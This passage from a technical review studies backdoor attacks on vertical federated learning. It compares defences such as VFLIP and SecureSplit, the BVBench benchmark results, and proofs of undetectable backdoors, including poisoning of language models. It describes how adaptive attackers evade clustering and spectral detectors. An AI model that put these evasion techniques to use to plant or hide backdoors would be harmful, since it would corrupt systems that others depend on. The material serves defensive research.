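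Tan and Shokri say they aim to make the two distributions approximately equal. If the comparison is with clean images from all classes, the distributions cannot be very close. When a model assigns 97% of triggered images to the target class but only about 10% of clean images, the total variation distance between the two groups' representations in that layer must be at least 0.87. The triggered images could still have matched clean images of the target class, which would be enough to defeat both filters because each is applied to one class at a time.

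A VFL client has less control than this attacker. It can freely change its own bottom model, and therefore its embeddings, but it cannot train the insurer's top model to hide the trigger in the layers above. The insurer could still look for separate groups of activations in those layers.

In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) let the attacker control only a small part of the training data. Their attacks include some triggered images with their correct labels, which discourages the network from treating the trigger as decisive, and they vary the trigger between images. The table shows the share of poisoned images that four defences removed on CIFAR-10. The attacks normally used 150 mislabelled images carrying a trigger. The last two columns are for the constrained attacks, one with a blended pattern and one with small patches.

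| Defence | Six earlier attacks | Blended pattern | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 54–98% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 6.9% | 0.0% |

The result for SPECTRE is the most informative because the other defences already had trouble with some earlier attacks. After SPECTRE filtered the data and the researchers retrained the network, the attack success rate was still 69.0% for the blended pattern and 94.8% for the patches.

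Making the attack harder to detect also made it less effective. With the blended pattern, the ASR without a defence fell from 89.0% to 56.5% as Qi and colleagues added more correctly labelled images, while the share of poisoned images that SPECTRE removed fell from 67.3% to zero. Poisoning more images did not solve the problem, because the attacks became much easier to detect once there were about 1,000 mislabelled images. Even at the settings that defeated all four defences, the clean and poisoned groups did not fully overlap when the researchers used the samples' true identities to find the best dividing line, although the groups were much closer together than under earlier attacks. The researchers leave open whether an attacker who controls only data could remove the difference completely.

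These experiments show that a backdoor can work without leaving a cluster that current tests can find, though other tests might still detect it. The results apply only partly to VFL because the attacks rely on mislabelled images, which a client cannot create. But a client can put its trigger on samples that keep their correct labels, and Cho and colleagues used a similar idea in their own adaptive test.

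### Backdoors with a proof of undetectability

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses cryptography to make a stronger claim. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it change the model's decision on any application by slightly altering the application. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, no efficient test can tell this model from an honestly trained one.

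"Undetectable" has two meanings in their work. In the black-box version, the bank can only submit inputs and see the answers. The company can use digital signatures to backdoor any classifier, and the bank can't feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. In the white-box version, the bank also sees every weight and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that this guarantee is strictly stronger, because the bank can still do everything it could in the black-box version.

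The white-box proofs cover particular kinds of model, including random Fourier features, a method that computes many random wave-like functions of the input and learns how to combine them. In this construction, the company uses the honest algorithm and the honest data, but chooses the supposedly random numbers so that they contain a hidden structure. The proof assumes that a mathematical problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard, and a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer assumes that sparse principal component analysis is hard. Goldwasser and colleagues observe that spectral methods cannot detect these backdoors unless they can also solve such problems.

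Unlike the bank, the insurer trains its own top model and picks its own random numbers, so the wearable maker cannot plant the hidden structure there. The wearable maker builds its own bottom model, but the insurer never sees that model. The proofs are also about inspecting a finished model, whereas the insurer inspects the embeddings it receives. The proofs do not show that poisoned training embeddings can escape every efficient test.

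Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that data poisoning would probably not be undetectable in their sense, because spectral defences have succeeded against it. Qi and colleagues weaken that reason somewhat by showing that data poisoning can defeat those defences. But they show this for only four known tests, and undetectability requires defeating every efficient test.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) constructs backdoors that no test can detect, even with unlimited computing power. The distribution of its backdoored models is at almost zero distance from that of honest models, whereas the 2022 guarantee allows a large distance if it is too hard for a test to exploit. This does not conflict with the 0.88 limit, which concerns triggered and clean inputs to a model rather than honest and backdoored models.

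*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) compares a backdoored model with a reference distribution of clean models. This distribution need not match what any particular training algorithm produces, so the undetectability guarantee is less useful against a defender who knows how the model was supposed to be trained. That defender might notice that the weights are unusual for the algorithm even if they fit the reference distribution perfectly.

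*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) is more encouraging for defenders. It considers backdoors whose trigger is a complicated rule, such as a pattern that depends on a secret key, that enters training only through the labels. A training procedure that installs the rule has, in effect, learned it from labelled examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and recover the rule to about the same accuracy. An attacker can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard to learn. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a learnable secret rule became easier to recover as the attack became more successful, while for a hard rule both the attack and the recovery stayed at chance.

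The insurer cannot rely on this result. In a VFL backdoor the labels are untampered, and the information about the trigger enters through the embeddings, which the theorem does not cover. The theorem also assumes that the defender has examples already marked as triggered or clean, but the insurer is still trying to find out which are which. Kaneko distinguishes recovering the rule from detecting that a backdoor exists.

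### How VFLIP and SecureSplit did against attackers who knew them

Two of the VFL defences have been tested against adaptive attackers, who know how the defence works. The tests vary different things, and neither covers all four constraints.

Cho and colleagues tested an attacker who, in the last epoch, also puts the trigger on customers from other classes so that VFLIP's autoencoder learns to stop flagging the combination. They varied how often the attacker did this, using both VILLAIN and the BadVFL attack by Xuan and colleagues.

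As the trigger became more common in other classes, the ASR under VFLIP rose slightly, while the ASR without a defence fell sharply. Cho and colleagues plot these results but give no numbers in the text. The trade-off makes sense because the labels are not poisoned. If the trigger appears equally often on low-risk and high-risk customers, it no longer helps the top model predict the label, so training tends to weaken the backdoor.

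This test is relevant because it targets the comparison across parties, on which VFLIP depends. It is still fairly narrow, because the attacker changes which customers carry the trigger without making the triggered embeddings resemble those of the target class. The masked autoencoder's success against the realistic false embeddings in *RIP* partly fills this gap, but those experiments did not combine the two approaches.

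Dou and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of SecureSplit, including the centre and radius of its filter, but let it vary only the trigger's magnitude. The attacker searches for the largest magnitude at which a poisoned embedding still falls inside the radius. The table gives the attack success rate when one of four clients is malicious.

| Data set | No defence | VFLIP | SecureSplit |
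|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| MNIST | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| CINIC-10 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| ImageNette | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

With three malicious clients among eight on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0.97 without a defence and 0.14 with SecureSplit. The 0.14 was SecureSplit's weakest result with several attackers. The other four attacks had ASRs between 0.04 and 0.07 under the defence.

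The adaptive attack may not have worked as designed. If the poisoned embeddings had passed the filter, the top model would have trained on them, and the ASR should have been closer to the undefended figure. The filter may have removed most of them. UMAP redraws its map for each batch, so an embedding that falls inside the radius during the attacker's search may fall outside it in training. Alternatively, the attacker may have had to shrink the trigger until it no longer worked, and the undefended models may have faced a larger one. Dou and colleagues don't report the final trigger magnitudes or how many poisoned embeddings passed, so we can't tell from the results what happened.

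The adaptive attack also repeats much of an earlier experiment, in which Dou and colleagues varied the trigger's magnitude from 0.5 to 8. SecureSplit kept the ASR below 0.10 throughout, so searching over magnitude was unlikely to find a serious weakness.

Changing a trigger's magnitude leaves most of its other properties unchanged. If the attacker adds the same vector $v$ to every poisoned customer's embedding, halving it to $v/2$ moves those embeddings closer to the clean ones, but they still all share the same shift. Halving the vector does not make them more typical of the target class or make their relation to the other parties' embeddings more natural. A defence could therefore resist triggers of every size and still fail against an attacker who matched the poisoned embeddings to the target class's distribution.

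SecureSplit's filter ignores the labels, so it has no basis for separating a false low-risk embedding from a genuine one in a similar position. It also runs only in training, so it would miss an attack that began at prediction.

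## How the detectors perform under common test conditions

Most of the results so far come from papers that propose a defence and also choose the attacks, data and settings for testing it. To avoid this, Zhao and colleagues designed a benchmark, BVBench, and used it to run nine attacks and eight defences in the same software with the same training settings, on five data sets whose features divide naturally between parties. Most of the attacks were weaker than originally reported, as were the defences.

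### The data and the scores

Zhao and colleagues use CIFAR-10, with its artificial split of each picture, only to check their versions of the published methods. They use other data sets for the main comparison.

| Data set | Contents | Parties | Classes | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Satellite images | 16 | 4 | 3,927 |
| KUHAR | Motion-sensor readings of human activities | 2 | 18 | 20,750 |
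| PTB-XL | Heart recordings and patient data | 3 | 5 | 16,244 |
| Vehicle | Sensor readings of passing vehicles | 2 | 3 | 78,823 |
| NUS-WIDE | Features of web images | 5 | 2 | 269,648 |

Zhao and colleagues trained every model for 50 epochs with the same optimiser and learning rate, because a real server could not tune these for each task. If a paper gave an attack or defence different settings for different data sets, they used its CIFAR-10 settings on every data set. This treats all methods alike, but it puts those that need tuning at a disadvantage.

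BVBench also reports macro-averaged F1, whereas earlier papers report accuracy. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of its precision (the share of samples the model assigns to the class that belong there) and its recall (the share of the class's members that the model assigns to it). Macro-averaging gives every class equal weight, regardless of size.

If 900 of 1,000 customers are high-risk, a model that labels everyone high-risk has an accuracy of 90%. Its F1 is 95% for the high-risk class and 0% for the low-risk class, so its macro-averaged F1 is only 47%. A low score in BVBench can therefore come from a model that performs poorly on small classes, and it isn't comparable with an accuracy figure from another paper.

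### Most attacks are weaker than reported

The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, of five of the nine attacks. The first row shows the ASR that a perfect classifier with no backdoor would get, which is above zero because BVBench also counts triggered samples from the target class. The LMP attack manipulates embeddings directly.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Satellite | KUHAR | PTB-XL | Vehicle | NUS-WIDE |
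|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect classifier, no backdoor | 10.0 | 25.0 | 5.6 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| He and colleagues | 88.0 | 100.0 | 72.1 | 98.8 | 87.6 | 82.0 |
| LMP | 92.0 | 69.4 | 36.4 | 58.3 | 96.2 | 100.0 |
| BadVFL (Xuan and colleagues) | 57.2 | 26.2 | 6.8 | 73.6 | 93.3 | 99.2 |
| Shen et al. | 26.3 | 21.1 | 7.9 | 78.4 | 95.1 | 98.4 |
| BadVFL (Naseri and colleagues) | 15.5 | 7.9 | 5.3 | 20.4 | 36.6 | 49.9 |

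The last attack had almost no effect anywhere. Zhao and colleagues conclude that no attack is consistently strong across data sets, but that seems too sweeping given the attack by He and colleagues, which never fell below 72%. However, when the attacker targeted every class of the satellite images at once, this attack succeeded completely for the largest class and failed for all the others.

Some attacks also damaged ordinary predictions. VILLAIN lowered the main-task score on KUHAR from 62.9% to 12.4%, which any server would notice. Other results depended on when training stopped. One attack's ASR on the vehicle data fell from 100% to 0% within two epochs and was back at 100% two epochs later.

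Zhao and colleagues argue that no existing attack is practical, because all nine need some knowledge of the task that a real client may lack. Shen et al. dispute part of this, arguing that the gradients a client receives contain enough information about the labels for it to choose which samples to poison. In BVBench, their method of inferring labels worked well on the vehicle data but failed on Satellite and PTB-XL. Even where the attack worked, lowering the quality of its labels by 20% could reduce the attack success rate by more than 25%.

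The assumption that clients know nothing may not hold in the insurer's case. The wearable maker probably knows that it is supplying data for insurance decisions, and one of its employees may have bought a policy, which would give it the single known sample that some attacks require. The insurer would be unwise to rely on its partners' ignorance.

### What the defences achieved

Each cell in the next table gives the main-task score, the ASR and the utility recovery as percentages. Utility recovery is the macro-averaged F1 on triggered samples. The ASR and recovery figures are averages over all nine attacks and all target classes. UBD stands for Universal Backdoor Defense, and GBD is the test-time detector by Yuan and colleagues.

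| Data set | No defence | VFLIP | VFLMonitor | UBD | GBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 63.7 / 37.3 / 48.2 | 18.7 / 30.6 / 17.6 | 56.2 / 30.7 / 49.8 | 66.1 / 36.3 / 41.9 | 60.9 / 21.2 / 43.2 |
| KUHAR | 62.8 / 20.5 / 27.2 | 0.3 / 6.2 / 0.3 | 26.2 / 7.1 / 16.2 | 50.6 / 21.5 / 28.5 | 60.0 / 15.2 / 26.0 |
| PTB-XL | 41.9 / 49.5 / 27.8 | 5.1 / 24.4 / 6.8 | 25.4 / 25.5 / 18.6 | 39.5 / 50.0 / 23.6 | 40.5 / 30.1 / 26.3 |
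| Vehicle | 83.7 / 73.7 / 35.7 | 22.4 / 33.6 / 21.3 | 62.5 / 29.0 / 31.8 | 83.1 / 72.1 / 31.6 | 81.1 / 37.6 / 32.1 |
| NUS-WIDE | 78.1 / 82.8 / 49.4 | 41.9 / 50.0 / 41.9 | 76.7 / 60.1 / 73.2 | 76.9 / 72.5 / 59.0 | 74.0 / 71.8 / 47.9 |

VFLIP lowered the ASR on KUHAR more than any other defence, from 20.5% to 6.2%, but the main-task score fell to 0.31%. A model that put every sample into one class containing about 3% of the data would score about the same.

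The other results suggest that the defended models may give nearly every input the same answer. If a model always gives the same answer, its ASR is 100% when that answer is the attacker's target and 0% otherwise. Its average ASR over all target classes is therefore one divided by the number of classes, or 5.6% on KUHAR, 33.3% on Vehicle and 50% on NUS-WIDE. VFLIP's figures are 6.2%, 33.6% and 50.0%. A perfect defence would have the same ASR, but the low main-task scores rule that out. On NUS-WIDE, the scores on clean and triggered samples are also both 41.94%, so VFLIP seems to have stopped the attacks there by making the model ignore its input.

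VFLMonitor had a similar but milder problem on KUHAR and PTB-XL. UBD preserved ordinary predictions in most cases but did little against the attacks, although Chen and colleagues, who designed it, had reported state-of-the-art protection against several types of attack.

GBD offered the best balance between reducing the ASR and preserving the main-task score. On the vehicle data, it cut the ASR from 73.7% to 37.6%, close to the 33.3% of a perfect classifier, and lowered the main-task score by less than three points. Its recovery figures are slightly below those without a defence, as expected of a method that flags samples without repairing them.

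### Stopping the attack without restoring the prediction

A defence that fully restored the model would have a utility recovery close to its main-task score. Zhao and colleagues conclude that none of the eight defences achieved this. For instance, VFLMonitor cut the ASR on Vehicle from 73.7% to 29.0%, but its utility recovery was only 31.8%, lower than with no defence.

NUS-WIDE is a partial exception. VFLMonitor's recovery there was 73.2%, only 3.5 points below its main-task score. Two general-purpose defences also did fairly well, with recoveries of 71.6% for adding noise to the gradients and 68.3% for normalising the embeddings. But NUS-WIDE has only two classes in BVBench, so a triggered sample moved out of the wrong class automatically lands in the right one, whereas with 18 classes it could land in any of 16 other wrong classes.

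The undefended results on KUHAR show that even a failed backdoor can do harm. The triggers sent only 20.5% of samples to the target class on average, but the F1 score was 27.2% on triggered samples, compared with 62.8% on clean ones. The model evidently assigned many triggered samples to a class that was neither correct nor the attacker's target. If the wearable maker only wanted to make the insurer's predictions unreliable, these attacks would succeed despite their low ASR.

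Averages over all nine attacks also hide how well a defence works against a strong attack. On KUHAR, six of the nine attacks had an ASR below 8% even without a defence, so the undefended average of 20.5% is far below the 36% to 72% of the other three. Averages over target classes hide differences too. On the satellite images, VFLIP kept the ASR below 10% for three of the four classes but increased it for the largest class. A model that assigned almost every image to the largest class would produce the same pattern.

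### Why the figures for VFLIP disagree

Four papers have tested VFLIP, with very different results. The table shows main-task scores and ASRs in per cent, first without VFLIP and then with it. The CIFAR-10 rows give accuracy and ASR under the VILLAIN attack. The last two rows give macro-averaged F1 and the average ASR over nine attacks.

| Test | Parties | Clients' network | Poison rate | Main task | ASR |
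|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 4 | VGG-19 | 10% | 76.8 → 75.2 | 87.0 → 3.2 |
| Cho and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 4 | VGG-19 | 50% | 75.5 → 73.9 | 99.8 → 2.8 |
| Dou and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 4 | Fully connected | 1% | 84 → 76 | 76 → 17 |
| *ProtoGuard-SL*, CIFAR-10 | 4 | Fully connected | 5% | 80 → 65 | 92 → 35 |
| *ProtoGuard-SL*, CIFAR-10 | 4 | VGG-19 | 5% | 83 → 68 | 87 → 27 |
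| Zhao and colleagues, NUS-WIDE | 5 | Fully connected | Varies | 78.1 → 41.9 | 82.8 → 50.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues, KUHAR | 2 | Fully connected | Varies | 62.8 → 0.3 | 20.5 → 6.2 |

The poison rate probably explains little of the spread. Cho and colleagues' rates appear to be shares of the target class, so their 10% would be about 1% of all samples on CIFAR-10. Dou and colleagues also used 1%, yet the ASR was 3% in one test and 17% in the other. Cho and colleagues also found that VFLIP stayed effective as the rate rose to 90%.

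The clients' network is not the main cause either. In *ProtoGuard-SL*'s tests, the ASR under VFLIP was still 27% with VGG-19, the network that Cho and colleagues used, and 37% with ResNet-18, another common image network.

Tuning is a more likely explanation. VFLIP flags an embedding if its anomaly score exceeds a threshold, and a badly chosen threshold would normally improve either accuracy or security at the expense of the other. In the tests by Dou and colleagues and in *ProtoGuard-SL*, accuracy and security were both worse than in the original paper. This suggests that the autoencoder, which predicts each party's embedding from the others', was less accurate. Both papers trained their models in batches of 5,000, but neither reports how it configured VFLIP. If they used the same batch size for the autoencoder, 20 passes through CIFAR-10 would give it only 200 updates for each of its two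 tasks.

The two papers share an author, so they are not fully independent of each other. Both also propose a competing defence, and researchers usually put more effort into tuning their own method than a rival's. But Cho and colleagues had a similar incentive to find settings that made VFLIP look good.

In BVBench, Zhao and colleagues had no defence of their own to promote, but they applied VFLIP's CIFAR-10 settings to very different data. VFLIP's autoencoder can fail badly when it is trained differently. When its developers, Cho and colleagues, used only one of its two training tasks, accuracy on their version of NUS-WIDE fell to about 50% in all four tests, and the ASR was 100% in two of them. Zhao and colleagues contacted the original researchers whenever they could not reproduce a published result, but their comparison of defences leaves out CIFAR-10, so it doesn't show whether their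 version of VFLIP works where the original did.

The number of parties may have worsened the results. VFLIP's autoencoder is trained to fill in missing embeddings, but when the server flags no party, it has to reconstruct the joint embedding with every part present. Its training inputs contain up to three embeddings when there are four parties, but only one when there are two, as in KUHAR and Vehicle. With two parties, a complete joint embedding is therefore unlike anything in its training. This can't explain the poor results with five and 16 parties.

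The vehicle data support the idea that reconstruction caused the main-task score to fall from 83.7% to 22.4%. If VFLIP detected triggers in these data as well as Zhao and colleagues report, false alarms cannot explain the drop. A server could avoid most of it by passing unflagged embeddings to the top model unchanged.

Nobody has yet published BVBench results for SecureSplit, ProtoGuard-SL or Hu and colleagues' FILTER. The low attack success rates reported for these defences come from their designers' own tests, as VFLIP's did in 2024.

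### Colluding and competing attackers

Zhao and colleagues also tested two malicious parties on NUS-WIDE. When both wanted the same target class, the attack success rate (ASR) was substantially higher than with one attacker. When they pursued different targets independently, they interfered with each other and the ASR fell. For example, if the wearable maker wants an applicant classified as low-risk and the clinic wants the same applicant classified as high-risk, at most one can succeed.

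When attackers colluded, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed close to its undefended level despite the defences. For VFLIP, this conflicts with earlier tests in which three of eight parties colluded. Cho and colleagues reported an ASR below 18% on every data set, and Dou and colleagues reported between 21% and 39% on CIFAR-10.

Collusion also makes VFLIP's majority vote less likely to flag an attacker. If each honest comparison again works 90% of the time, the chance of flagging a given attacker among five parties falls from 95% with one attacker to 73% with two, because all three honest parties must then vote against it.

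When two attackers had different targets, Zhao and colleagues found that VFLIP sometimes blocked one attacker's backdoor while the other's success rate rose. Suppressing one backdoor could have helped the other, but the same pattern would appear if the defended model predicted the same class for almost every input, because the attacker targeting that class would succeed nearly every time. Averaging the two attackers' success rates would hide the problem.

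### Most alarms are false when triggers are rare

A detector can have good error rates and still be of little use to the insurer. Suppose that one application in 1,000 carries a trigger and that a detector has a true positive rate (TPR) of 95% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%. Out of 100,000 applications:

- 100 carry a trigger, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 are clean, and the detector flags 4,995 of them.

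The insurer gets 5,090 alarms, of which 95 (1.9%) are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.095%, or roughly one false alarm per 1,050 clean applications.

If the server tests each party separately, false alarms become more common as the number of parties grows. With 16 parties, as in the satellite data, and an independent 5% chance of a false alarm for each, 56% of clean queries would set off at least one alarm.

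Automatic repair avoids the need to review every alarm, but it introduces errors on clean applications. If repair restored the correct prediction for 80% of flagged applications, it would correct 76 triggered ones but leave about 1,000 clean ones with a wrong prediction. The undefended model would have classified most of those clean applications correctly.

The detector's alarms are much more useful during training because the poisoned samples are concentrated in one class. In a class of 5,000 customers with 500 poisoned, the same detector would flag 475 poisoned customers and 225 clean ones, so 68% of its alarms in that class would be real. A clean class of the same size would produce about 250 alarms instead of 700, so the insurer could identify the attacked class from the totals even if it couldn't be sure about any one customer.

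### Why the server cannot just drop a suspected party

Suppose an alarm points to the wearable maker. The insurer might want to predict this applicant's risk from the clinic's embedding alone, but its top model expects both. The first layer of a typical top model computes

$$W_1e_1 + W_2e_2 + b,$$

where $e_1$ is the wearable maker's embedding, $e_2$ is the clinic's, and training has set $W_1$, $W_2$ and $b$ to work together. Replacing $e_1$ with zeros removes the first term without adjusting the others. Zero is not necessarily a neutral value either, since it may correspond to an unusual activity record. Replacing $e_1$ with its average is safer, but the model then treats a bedridden applicant and an athlete as having the same activity level.

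Zhao and colleagues say that properly excluding a party usually means rebuilding the system from scratch. The clinic would have to take part in the new training, and the finished model would permanently lose the information in the activity data. The insurer would be unlikely to do this because of one alarm when 98% of alarms are false.

As a fallback, the insurer could train a second top model that uses only the clinic's embeddings, although the clinic's bottom model has learned to complement the activity data rather than replace them. An attacker could also exploit this fallback. If the wearable maker deliberately made its embeddings look suspicious, the insurer would ignore them, which might benefit an applicant whose activity data were worse than their health record.

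### What a server needs before it can inspect anything

All of these tests require embeddings that the server can read, which conflicts with privacy because an embedding can reveal something about the data behind it. *PVF-FD* (2025) therefore uses homomorphic encryption, which lets the server calculate with embeddings it cannot read. The scheme can still detect free-riders, parties that join the system without contributing properly, but it was built only for that purpose and does not check for backdoors.

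Backdoor tests are harder to run on encrypted data. A squared norm requires only multiplication and addition, which homomorphic encryption handles fairly well. Medians, nearest neighbours and thresholds require comparisons, which take much more computation. Someone also has to decrypt the result. Encryption does not stop the attacker, because it hides a manipulated embedding just as well as an unmanipulated one. One of the nine attacks in BVBench, BAEVFL, was designed for encrypted systems.

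Secure aggregation lets the server learn only the sum of the parties' vectors, so it can't run VFLIP or any other test that examines parties separately. Tests on the sum are weaker. In the 512-dimension example, a test using the trigger's known direction caught 95% of triggered embeddings at an FPR of 1%. If the server receives only the sum of four independent embeddings, the standard deviation in that direction doubles while the trigger stays the same size, and the test catches about 37%.

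Many tests also need embeddings that are known to be clean, and these are hard to obtain even with the wearable maker's agreement. The insurer could pay trusted people to wear the devices, but the wearable maker would still compute their embeddings and could behave honestly for those customers while attacking others. The clean embeddings would also go out of date whenever the parties retrained their models, because the same activity data would then produce different embeddings.

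Finally, the insurer must choose its thresholds without having seen the attack. It can estimate the FPR from customers it believes to be honest, but it has no triggered embeddings from which to estimate the TPR. It faces the same problem when choosing how many top classes VFLMonitor should compare for each party. A researcher can work out the best number afterwards by using knowledge of which samples carry a trigger, which the insurer doesn't have.

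Even the FPR is hard to measure when it must be very low. If a detector raises five false alarms on 5,000 clean embeddings, the estimated rate is 0.1%, about what the insurer needs for half of its alarms to be real. But with so few false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.03% and 0.23%. If the TPR really were 95%, the share of real alarms could be anywhere from 29% to 75%.
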